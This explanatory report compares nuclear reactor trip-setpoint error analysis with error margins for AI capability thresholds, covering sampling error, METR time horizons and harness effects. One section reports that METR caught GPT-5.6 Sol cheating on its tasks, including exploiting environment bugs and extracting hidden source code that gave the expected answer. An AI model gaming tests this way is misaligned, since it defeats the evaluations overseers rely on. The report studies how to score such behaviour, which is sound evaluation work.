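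NEI's October 2008 draft, *Appendix A Examples*, lists the setpoint dispute that led to TSTF-493 among cases in which the trade association thought NRC staff had changed their reading of the rules without proper process. NEI said the issue had shifted from Method 3 to calibration, and then to which settings the rule covers. In May 2008, staff had concluded that the legal settings could include every automatic function in the specifications that deals with anticipated occurrences or design basis accidents, the rarer and more severe events that a plant must withstand. NEI held that the duty to protect safety limits applies only to anticipated occurrences. It also complained that the NRC had declined to review either of the technical reports NEI had submitted, including the MPR study.

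The record partly supports this complaint. In February 2004, the NRC told NEI that Method 3 raised no significant generic concerns that would prevent the agency from issuing pending amendments (Leeds, 2004). Later that year, NRC staff sent an owner a question stating that Method 3 was unacceptable unless modified. They rewrote the question in February 2005 to focus on compliance with section 50.36, whatever method the owner used.

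The NRC denied that it had reversed itself, saying its earlier statements meant only that staff had not yet decided whether Method 3 raised a compliance issue. This explanation fits the February letter, in which the NRC promised further work on its concerns and did not mention compliance. NEI's account also oversimplifies the sequence of events, because the 2005 letter already covered the reset, the test of whether a channel is working, and the possibility that the rule applied beyond the usual protection systems.

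NEI's complaint about the regulatory issue summary is stronger. NEI reported that the staff would not accept an application to raise the power of the Monticello plant in Minnesota unless the owner committed to following the summary's guidance. If so, a document that the NRC had described as requiring no action had become a condition for reviewing an application. In the 2010 notice, the NRC also asks owners who choose Option B to discuss how their plant meets that guidance. An owner could still decline to follow the guidance, but would have to give up the amendment or argue for another approach.

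### The allowable value since 2014

The NRC had updated its 2014 draft guide for final publication, but staff then came to expect a major revision of the ISA standard, and the agency turned to that standard instead.

In the 2018 standard, ISA's committee defined the allowable value, the limiting and nominal setpoints, and the as-found and as-left tolerances. The NRC found these definitions consistent with its understanding and with TSTF-493. The standard's diagram no longer shows how the allowable value relates to the nominal setpoint. No single drawing could be right for all three methods, because in the worked example the two values are 6.9 psi apart under Methods 1 and 3 but 2.2 psi apart under Method 2. After publishing the standard, ISA said the committee would next revise the recommended practice.

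Owners still calculate allowable values. Basta (2023), in *Supplemental Information Regarding Addition of Feedwater Isolation on Steam Generator Level High-High*, sent the NRC a recent example from Duke Energy's Robinson plant in South Carolina. Duke had applied in September 2022 to add a protective function to the plant's specifications. The function shuts off the water supply to the steam generators if the level in one of them gets too high. Duke's new accident analysis relies on it and assumes that it acts by 97 percent of the instrument's span. The setpoint is 75 percent, and the allowable value is:

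allowable value = 75 + 1.16 = 76.16 percent of span

The supplement was needed partly because the supporting calculation had an inequality reversed. The application correctly gave the allowable value as a maximum, but the calculation gave it as a minimum. Read literally, the calculation would have rejected a channel set correctly at 75 percent and accepted one at 90 percent. Duke's engineers corrected the sign and then clarified how to apply the value.

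The engineers label the 1.16 percent GAFT, apparently short for group as-found tolerance. The sum has the form of Method 3, a setpoint plus an allowance for what a test can reveal. But Duke's engineers start from the actual setpoint, which is 22 percent of span from the analytical limit, so the result is still almost 21 percent of span from that limit. In the worked example, the same approach would put the allowable value at 2,385 + 6.9, or about 2,392 psig. That is stricter than the 2,396 psig that Methods 1 and 2 give, and a channel that failed the test would have moved further than its engineers expected.

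## Errors missing from the calculation

A setpoint test can show that a channel has moved further than its engineers expected, but it can't reveal an error that arises outside the tested equipment. If engineers leave such an error out of the calculation, a channel can pass every test and still trip too late. Three omissions of this kind each affected many US reactors because the plants shared a design or a supplier.

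### The plate in the steam generator

At Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant in California, the protection system trips the reactor if the water in a steam generator gets too low to carry away the reactor's heat. The same signal starts auxiliary pumps that supply more water. In early 2002, the setpoint was 7.2 percent of the span of the narrow-range level instruments. These instruments cover only the top quarter of the range of a separate wide-range instrument.

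On 9 February 2002, a valve failed shut and cut off the water supply to one steam generator. The narrow-range water level reading fell to 7.5 percent and steadied just above the setpoint. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 54 seconds after the valve closed. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), later determined that the real level had already dropped below the setpoint.

Each level instrument measures the pressure difference between two points, one above and one below a horizontal plate inside the steam generator. More pressure at the lower point normally means more water. But once the water is below the plate, steam has to push through holes in the plate, and pressure builds up underneath. The instruments therefore read too high, and the error grows with the steam flow.

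Westinghouse's setpoint formula already had a term for effects outside the instrument, such as uneven temperature in a pipe. The engineers left the plate's effect out of that term because they didn't know about it. Calibration could not have revealed the omission because the transmitters measured the pressure difference correctly. All three narrow-range channels had the same error, so requiring two of them to agree gave no protection against it. According to the NRC inspection report *Diablo Canyon* (2002), no event had challenged this trip since PG&E installed the transmitters in 1991.

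The setpoint had once been 15 percent. PG&E's *License Amendment Request 03-12* (2003) explains that the company lowered it in 1989 to reduce needless trips, and justified the change with more accurate transmitters and an improved calculation. The public version of the calculation does not give the size of the plate error at Diablo Canyon, but Westinghouse warned that compensating for it could take up to about 9 percent of span at some plants. Even if Diablo Canyon's analytical limit had been at the bottom of the narrow range, the gap between limit and setpoint would have been only 7.2 percent.

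The pressure channel in the worked example shows how better instruments can make an omission more dangerous. Suppose that the channel has an unknown bias of 12 psi that delays the trip, on top of its known bias of 4 psi. The owner then halves every known error, including the known bias, which reduces the total loop uncertainty from 16 to 8 psi, and raises the setpoint by the same 8 psi. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the chances of a late trip are:

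| | Original instruments | More accurate instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Trip setpoint (psig) | 2,385 | 2,393 |
| Gap to the analytical limit, less the known bias (psi) | 25 − 4 = 21 | 17 − 2 = 15 |
| The same gap, less the unknown bias too (psi) | 9 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the random errors (psi) | 6 | 3 |
| Calculated chance | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Real chance, with the unknown bias | 7 percent | 16 percent |

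The calculated risk falls by a factor of about 800, while the real risk more than doubles. A small computed uncertainty reflects only the errors included in the calculation. An owner who uses it to justify a smaller gap gives up margin that might have covered the errors left out.

### A conflicting reading

PG&E had evidence of the error on the day of the trip. The wide-range instrument read about 16 percent when the operators tripped the reactor and then fell to 10 percent, according to the NRC's *Information Notice 2002-10* (2002). The bottom of the narrow range corresponds to about 75 percent on the wide range, so the narrow-range instruments should have been below the bottom of their scale. The plate also affected the wide-range instrument, but the same pressure error is a much smaller share of its longer span.

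PG&E's staff trusted the narrow-range instruments, which are safety grade, and looked for a fault in the other instrument. They reasoned that it read low because technicians had calibrated it for a cold plant. NRC staff questioned the low reading in a telephone call that evening. PG&E put the question into a process that allowed 30 days to resolve it, and restarted the reactor the next day. NRC inspectors later found that PG&E's staff had left blank a three-page form for recording how the plant had behaved. The plant's staff had concentrated on why the valve failed and had not checked whether the automatic trip should have acted.

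On 14 February, Westinghouse told PG&E about the plate. It had discovered the effect in 1998, while using new computer models to design replacement steam generators. In a supplement to its notice, NRC (2002) reports that Westinghouse began to assess the older generators in late 1999 and was about to warn owners when the valve failed. The inspectors had earlier written that Westinghouse apparently did not recognize the effect on older generators until 2001. On either account, Westinghouse had known of the effect for years before the plants corrected for it.

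Within hours, PG&E declared the instruments inoperable at both reactors, ordered operators to trip the reactor by hand if a steam generator lost its water supply, and cut power to 60 percent. At that power, the steam flow was low enough for the old setpoint to work. The next day it raised the setpoint to 15 percent and returned to full power. Callaway, a plant in Missouri, began reducing power to below 30 percent, and Salem in New Jersey went to 38 percent. Sequoyah in Tennessee raised its setpoint from 10.7 to 15 percent by switching on a feature meant for accident conditions.

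PG&E kept the same calculation method but later added five error terms for this trip, including one for the plate. The company did not expect the higher setpoint to cause more needless trips, because it had improved its water level control since 1989.

The NRC rated the failure to find the problem promptly as having very low safety significance. Simulations showed that the automatic trip would have come 30 to 40 seconds late, and other trips also protected the core. But the rating covered only the risk during the five days between the restart and the discovery, not during the nearly 13 years in which the setpoint was too low.

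### Oil loss in Rosemount transmitters

The more accurate transmitters that PG&E cited in 1989 were Rosemount Model 1154s, one of the two models in which oil loss mainly occurred. Oil loss had no known part in the 2002 event, but it was another source of error that setpoint calculations had left out.

Figures for accuracy, drift and response time are for a transmitter that is full of oil. A leak makes the transmitter sluggish, and can also cause drift or stop it from following the pressure over its whole range. The error grows with the leak, so data from healthy transmitters cannot be used to bound it.

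In the invented turbine trip, pressure rises at 50 psi per second and peaks 30 psi below the safety limit. If a leak lengthened the transmitter's time constant from 0.5 to 2 seconds, the trip would come 1.5 seconds later on a long ramp, and pressure would rise another 75 psi, peaking 45 psi above the safety limit. The 16 psi allowance for measurement error would be too small to prevent this.

The evidence came largely from faulty transmitters that owners had returned for analysis. The manufacturer could compare units from many plants, but each owner saw only its own failures. In a 1994 inspection summary, the NRC described an apparent violation in which, from about August 1984 to December 1988, Rosemount did not inform all its customers of the oil loss.

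The NRC's *Bulletin 90-01* (1990) asked every reactor owner to promptly identify the Rosemount transmitters affected by loss of fill-oil and take action. According to the NRC's *Issue 176*, the concern was with transmitters made before 11 July 1989. Centerior Energy's *Update on Potential Loss of Fill-Oil in Rosemount Transmitters* (1990) explains that the owner of the Perry plant in Ohio had to revise its first answer within months, mainly because Rosemount had updated its original notice. The NRC requested further action in a supplement (1992).

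In a 1994 letter, the NRC recorded Rosemount's account of six newer transmitters that had also failed because of low oil. Three had broken fill tubes and three had failed glass-to-metal seals, although Rosemount had confirmed only one of the seal failures.

Owners could keep using suspect transmitters if they watched for signs of a leak. One sign is drift that continues in the same direction from one calibration to the next. Such a trend is also a sign that a setpoint calculation that treats drift as random no longer applies.

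### Gas in the reference legs

A boiling water reactor makes steam in the reactor vessel itself, and its protection system relies on measurements of the water level there. The level instruments compare the pressure of the water in the vessel with that of a column of water in a separate tube, called the reference leg. The calculation assumes that the reference leg stays full. If the leg loses water, the instruments read too high, by roughly an inch for each inch lost.

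During normal operation, gases that do not condense can dissolve in the water in the leg. When the reactor's pressure falls, they come out of solution and push water out of the leg. An NRC letter credits Paul Blanch with alerting the agency to the problem. The agency called in the owners' group in July 1992 and wrote to all owners of these reactors on 19 August.

That letter, the NRC's Generic Letter 92-04, *Resolution of the Issues Related to Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation* (1992), let the plants keep running. Analyses by the owners' group and General Electric had found that significant errors could occur if the pressure dropped abruptly below 450 psig. The NRC concluded that in the accidents it reviewed, the automatic safety systems would start well above that pressure, and other signals would also start emergency cooling. It expected the two or four legs at each plant to hold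 different amounts of gas, so operators would notice conflicting readings. It also wrote that a gradual loss of pressure would cause a smaller error.

In December, the NRC gave owners more time to plan permanent changes while the industry ran tests. On 21 January 1993, operators at WNP-2, a plant in Washington State, saw a level error of 32 inches during a normal reactor cooldown. The error took about two hours to disappear. It would be 53 percent of span on an instrument with a 60-inch span, compared with a total loop uncertainty of 2 percent in the worked example.

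The error at WNP-2 undermined part of the argument for waiting. That argument dealt mainly with accidents that begin at full power, when safety systems act before the pressure has fallen far. During a cooldown the pressure is already low, and a falsely high water-level reading could stop the plant from automatically closing off a leak. In the worst such leak the owners' group analysed, water drained out of the vessel through a cooling line, and the core could reach 2,000 °F in as little as 16 minutes if nothing replaced the water.

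The NRC's *Bulletin 93-03* (1993) gave owners 15 days to start monitoring the level instruments more closely, restrict valve work that could drain the vessel, and warn operators about misleading readings. Owners were also to train operators by 30 July and modify the equipment at the next cold shutdown after that date. In January 2002, the NRC (2002) warned of a potential design weakness in one such modification, which feeds water back into the legs.

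### Protection before the error is known

Information from outside the channel revealed these errors: a reading from a different instrument, failures collected from many plants, or a concern about the physics. Routine setpoint tests found none of them. Outside information helps only if someone has the authority to act on it before explaining it fully. At Diablo Canyon, the staff restarted despite having the conflicting reading.

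Owners could take stopgap measures without an exact figure for the error. They ran the reactor at a power where the error was small, moved the setpoint by a large amount, or told operators to act on a different signal. But they had to know roughly when the error would occur. In 1992, the NRC misjudged this for the reference legs, and its first measures did not protect the plants during a cooldown. An AI developer might not know even roughly when a test score would be wrong.

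### The dispute over CANDU overpower trips

Engineers can also agree on the list of errors but disagree about the statistics. This happened in Canada over the neutron overpower trips in CANDU reactors, which hold their fuel in several hundred channels. Operators refuel some channels while the reactor runs, so the distribution of power keeps changing. Detectors at fixed points in the core must trip the reactor before the fuel in any channel gets too hot.

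In simplified form, the traditional method takes many possible power distributions and finds the channel with the least margin in each. Engineers then add an allowance for errors in that channel's calculated margin and in the detectors. As a reactor ages, its channels widen and more water bypasses the fuel, which reduces the margin, so the setpoint has to come down. The owner may then have to run the reactor below full power.

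The proposed alternative used extreme value statistics, the mathematics of the largest or smallest of many values. Suppose 480 channels all have a true power of 100 units, and each calculated power has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The largest of 480 such errors is usually about three standard deviations, so the highest calculated power will be about 103, which overstates the highest true power. Engineers who correct for this can justify a higher setpoint.

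The correction is right only if the calculated powers scatter around the true ones. Suppose instead that the calculation gives 100 for every channel because it smooths out real differences between them, and the true powers scatter around 100. The highest true power is then about 103, so the setpoint should be lower. The errors are the same size in both cases, but the correction has the opposite sign. The errors must also be independent, because an error shared by all 480 channels moves the highest power by its full amount.

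Engineers cannot tell from a standard deviation alone which case applies. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses the plants, therefore had to judge the reasoning behind the method as well as the error figures. Until engineers can show where the errors come from, the lower setpoint is safer, although the owner may lose power output.

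## Sampling error in AI capability scores

A developer measures what an AI model can do by giving it a set of questions or tasks and calculating the share it gets right. Like any instrument reading, this score contains error, and statisticians largely agree on how to handle one part of it, sampling error. Sampling error arises because the test contains only some of the questions the developer could have asked, and because a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

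Miller (2024), of the AI company Anthropic, set out the basic formulas for sampling error in language model scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He observed that developers usually print the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether chance could explain the lead. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a large, unseen population of possible questions. A model's true score is the share of that population it would answer correctly.

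This view suits a trigger because the harm a model could do depends on its general ability rather than its performance on 100 particular questions. A developer and a regulator could instead define the limit as a score on those exact questions. Only variation between attempts would then matter, so the margin could be smaller, but they would need another reason to think that a model reaching the limit was dangerous.

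### The 80 percent example

If the questions are independent, the standard error of a score (the standard deviation it would have over many such tests) is:

standard error = √(true score × (1 − true score) ÷ number of questions)

Suppose that a developer must pause once a model's true score reaches 80 percent, and that the test has 100 questions. The 80 percent plays the part of the analytical limit:

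standard error at the limit = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 4 points

trigger = 80 − 1.645 × 4 = 73.4 percent

The one-sided factor of 1.645 comes from General Electric's setpoint method and leaves a 5 percent chance that a model exactly at the limit scores below the trigger. The two-sided factor of 1.96 would halve that chance and lower the trigger to 72.2 percent. The standard error of the mean is the right measure here because the limit applies to an average over questions. A reactor engineer needs a tolerance interval instead because each transmitter has its own error.

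A score on 100 questions is a whole number, so the developer has to choose between 73 and 74 as the threshold. If the developer acts on scores of 74 or above, a model at the limit has a 5.6 percent chance of going unnoticed, by the exact binomial formula. Acting at 73 or above lowers that chance to 3.4 percent.

As in a reactor, the margin causes needless stops. A model with a true score of 70 percent would reach 74 in about 22 percent of tests. A longer test reduces the problem only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The developer would need about 1,080 independent questions to cut the margin from 6.6 to 2 points.

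### Questions that share a source

Test questions often come in groups. Several may refer to the same passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get most of them wrong. The correction comes from survey sampling, and Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it on real AI results. It multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (questions per group − 1) × correlation within groups

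If the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group:

design effect = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

standard error = 4 × √3 = 6.9 points

trigger = 80 − 1.645 × 6.9 = 68.6 percent

The 100 questions now carry as much information as 33 independent ones. A model with a true score of 70 percent would set off the trigger more than half the time.

A correlation of 0.5 is high but plausible. Miller compared standard errors with and without the correction on three real tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only about 10 percent. If all the groups in a test were the same size, these figures would imply correlations of about 0.54, 0.28 and 0.1 respectively,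 so a developer can't use one standard value for every test.

Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates, with many variants of each. A small model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals calculated without accounting for the grouping were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99 to 51 percent.

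The textbook formula predicted that spread would increase 2.8-fold, but it increased 3.5-fold on problems Qiu had held back. The formula assumes an unlimited pool of templates, but a draw of 100 used up much of the actual pool, so its scores varied unusually little. Once Qiu corrected for this, the prediction matched the measured increase almost exactly.

Grouping matters less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The correlation between tasks from the same project is only about 0.04, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random from the full set raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

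A test with very few groups has too little data to estimate its own correlation. When Qiu resampled whole projects from a tested set of two, only 53 percent of the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true score. With one project, none did, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. Using a correlation from earlier results raised the figure to about 95 percent. Engineers at the Bruce plants similarly pooled records from many transmitters because one transmitter had too few. But the correlation on SWE-bench Verified varied about tenfold between AI systems, so a value from older models may not fit the model that a trigger has to detect.

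### Small tests and low limits

A margin of 1.645 standard errors assumes that scores follow a bell curve, an assumption the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for averages of many independent results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this assumption on simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time, and it did so less often on smaller tests.

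This problem arises partly because analysts normally calculate the standard error from the observed score. If a model fails every question, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error at each possible true score. The 80 percent example follows Wilson's approach by using the standard error at the limit.

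The difference is greatest when the limit is low, as it might be for a dangerous skill. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and the test has 20 questions:

standard error at the limit = √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 20) = 4.9 points

trigger = 5 − 1.645 × 4.9 = −3 percent

Even a score of zero, the lowest possible, does not show that a model is below the limit, because a model with a true score of 5 percent would fail all 20 questions 36 percent of the time. To show that the model is below the limit, the developer needs at least 59 independent questions, and the model has to fail them all. The arithmetic is the same as for Wilks' 59 computer runs.

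For small tests with grouped questions, Miller's corrected standard error also gives intervals that are too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that models the groups had the right coverage at every test size. The comparison somewhat favours that method, because the data were simulated from the model it assumes. When they used data that didn't match its assumptions, the method generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

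### What repeated runs can and can't reduce

A developer can give the model each question several times and average the results. Miller separates the variance into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ runs per question) ÷ number of questions

Repeating each question reduces only the variance between runs. If a model has an 80 percent chance of success on every question, all the variance is between runs, and ten runs per question cut the standard error from 4 to 1.3 points. If it always solves the same 80 percent of questions and always fails the rest, repetition doesn't reduce the standard error.

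Real tests fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research nonprofit METR, covers software tasks. It reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has an even chance of success on each mixed task, two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between tasks. If the same share applied to the 80 percent example, six runs per question would reduce the standard error from 4 points to 3.4, and no number of runs could bring it below 3.3.

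*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports similar results on programming problems. Repeated runs could narrow the intervals by at most 23 percent, and by 14 percent for the median model.

An analyst who counts every run as a new question will greatly overstate the precision. Six runs on 100 questions would be treated as 600 questions, giving a standard error of 1.6 points and a trigger at 77.3 percent. The real standard error is 3.4 points, so a model at the limit would score below that trigger about 21 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

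Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, also makes repeated answers agree. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce the variance. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly between one-third and 1 across questions, so its true score is 67 percent. At zero temperature it always gives its more likely answer, and the score rises to 75 percent, which trades random error for a bias of 8 points.

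Some triggers might depend on the change in score from one model to the next. If each score has a standard error of 4 points and the models answer different questions, the difference has a standard error of 5.7 points. If they answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 4 points, because both scores share some of the error from the choice of questions, and that part cancels. Similarly, using an unchanged test gauge for two calibrations cancels part of the error in the difference between them.

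### METR's interval for the time horizon

METR expresses a model's capability as a time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages their successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it relies on an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. It then runs the model about six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

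ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

At the time horizon the two chances are equal, so the left side is zero and:

time horizon = 2^(*a* ÷ *b*)

METR (2026) calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which resamples the task families, tasks and runs and recalculates the horizon for each resample. The middle 95 percent of these horizons form the interval. Because whole families enter or drop out together, the bootstrap accounts for correlation between related tasks, much as the design effect does.

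These are some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

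The first three rows date from January 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to a test that the best models had nearly exhausted. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks were as long as that. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, and beyond 16 hours there were almost none. A rough calculation shows how little five tasks can establish. In the 2025 paper, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. On METR's curve, that means each doubling of task length near the horizon lowers the success rate by about 15 points. If a model solves about half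 of five tasks, the standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 5) = 22 points

One standard error is about one and a half doublings, or a factor of 2.8 in either direction. The actual interval is narrower because the shorter tasks also help determine the curve.

If each resample draws 79 task families with replacement, any given family is missing from about 37 percent of the resamples. When the missing families contain most of the long tasks that the model failed, too few failures remain to limit the estimated horizon, which can rise far beyond the length of the longest tasks. Adding long tasks reduces this error. When METR raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

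The bootstrap covers only sampling error and keeps METR's human times and the form of the curve fixed. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. By their analysis, raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is far easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

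METR has since published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dated 20 November, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the updated suite includes much longer tasks and, citing The Information, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

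Given a doubling time, an error allowance can be expressed in months. Suppose the limit is a horizon of 40 hours. METR (2026) puts its usual error bars at about a factor of 2 in each direction. An allowance of that size would place the trigger at 20 hours, 3.6 months before a model on the trend reached the limit. The upper end of the error bar for Mythos Preview is 3.4 times its 16-hour horizon. An allowance that large would place the trigger at about 12 hours, more than six months before the limit.

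### A developer's threshold in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is an example of a fixed limit compared with an estimate that has a wide interval. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development more closely. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

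METR spent 11 weeks checking that claim from inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3. Both ranges include the threshold of 2, so neither shows whether Anthropic had crossed it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra thought the company seemed to have crossed it.

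Neither 80,000 Hours nor thezvi mentions a margin for error between the line and the estimate that would require Anthropic to act. Outsiders would also struggle to calculate one. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The published interval is still enough for a rough figure. Its upper end is 1.47 times the estimate. If the relative error were the same near the line, Anthropic would have to act at:

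trigger = 2 ÷ 1.47 = 1.36 times the earlier rate

thezvi recalls two estimates from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. One was at least 1.5 and the other about 1.7. Both are below the line but above 1.36, so if they measure the same thing as METR's figure, a trigger with this allowance would have required action before METR published its assessment.

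## Errors in AI measurement that have no agreed model

Adding questions to a test shrinks its sampling error but not the errors that come from how people write, run and mark it. Some of those errors are many times larger than the sampling margin. For each one, as for drift in a transmitter, a setpoint engineer would ask which way it pushes the reading, whether it depends on other errors, what standard could reveal it, and whether its size in old equipment predicts its size in new equipment.

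The direction matters because an AI trigger, like a trip on rising pressure, acts too late when the reading is too low.

### Harness and effort

A harness is the software, tools and settings through which testers run an AI model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of scores, each from a different harness, for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra that preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

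ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
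| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The smallest gap is more than five times the 6.6-point sampling margin in the 80 percent example. If a developer had used that example's 73.4 percent trigger for this test, Astra would have scored above it at every effort setting in one harness and at none in the other.

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and holds that a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. But for a trigger that concerns what a model can do with its developer's own tools, the Standard harness gives too low a score. Comparing scores from different harnesses also distorts trends. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The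 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, and the change of harness accounts for about 37 of the 92 points between the two scores.

OpenAI had already run a controlled comparison on Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but it uses these same settings in its own products.

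Elicitation is how hard testers try to bring out a capability, and effort is one part of it. In the Standard harness, Astra's score varies by 45 points with effort alone, and low effort gives a worse result than none. More money, better prompts or extra tools might raise a score further. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems $300 per problem to settle 68 open mathematical conjectures, and Astra settled two of them, or 3 percent. A fixed budget makes the models comparable, but it doesn't show what Astra would do with $3,000 per problem. Weak elicitation normally makes the reading too low, but the size of the error is much harder to find, because nobody knows what the best possible elicitation would produce.

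### How to mark a model that cheats

METR (2026) encountered a different problem in June, when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol its time horizon tasks. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

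METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

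The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons have doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, the choice of marking rule can change the estimate by about as much as 18 months of progress.

The usual rule, which counts exploits as failures, probably underestimates a model's capability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting every exploit as a success probably overestimates capability, unless the trigger is meant to detect skill at finding exploits. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the scoring error depends on the harness.

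METR still assessed Sol, using benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that it was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This inference is reasonable for an assessment but of little use for a trigger, which has to detect a model that departs from the trend.

### Faulty questions

Early estimates of how many test questions are unfair or have wrong answer keys can be far too low, even though these errors look easier to deal with because experts can inspect the questions. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In second reviews of a random subsample, Epoch AI found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* records. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier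 4 (v2)* gives a higher final count of 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which is 42 percent of the original 350 and about eight times the 5 percent that an engineer might have entered as a documented bound after the second reviews.

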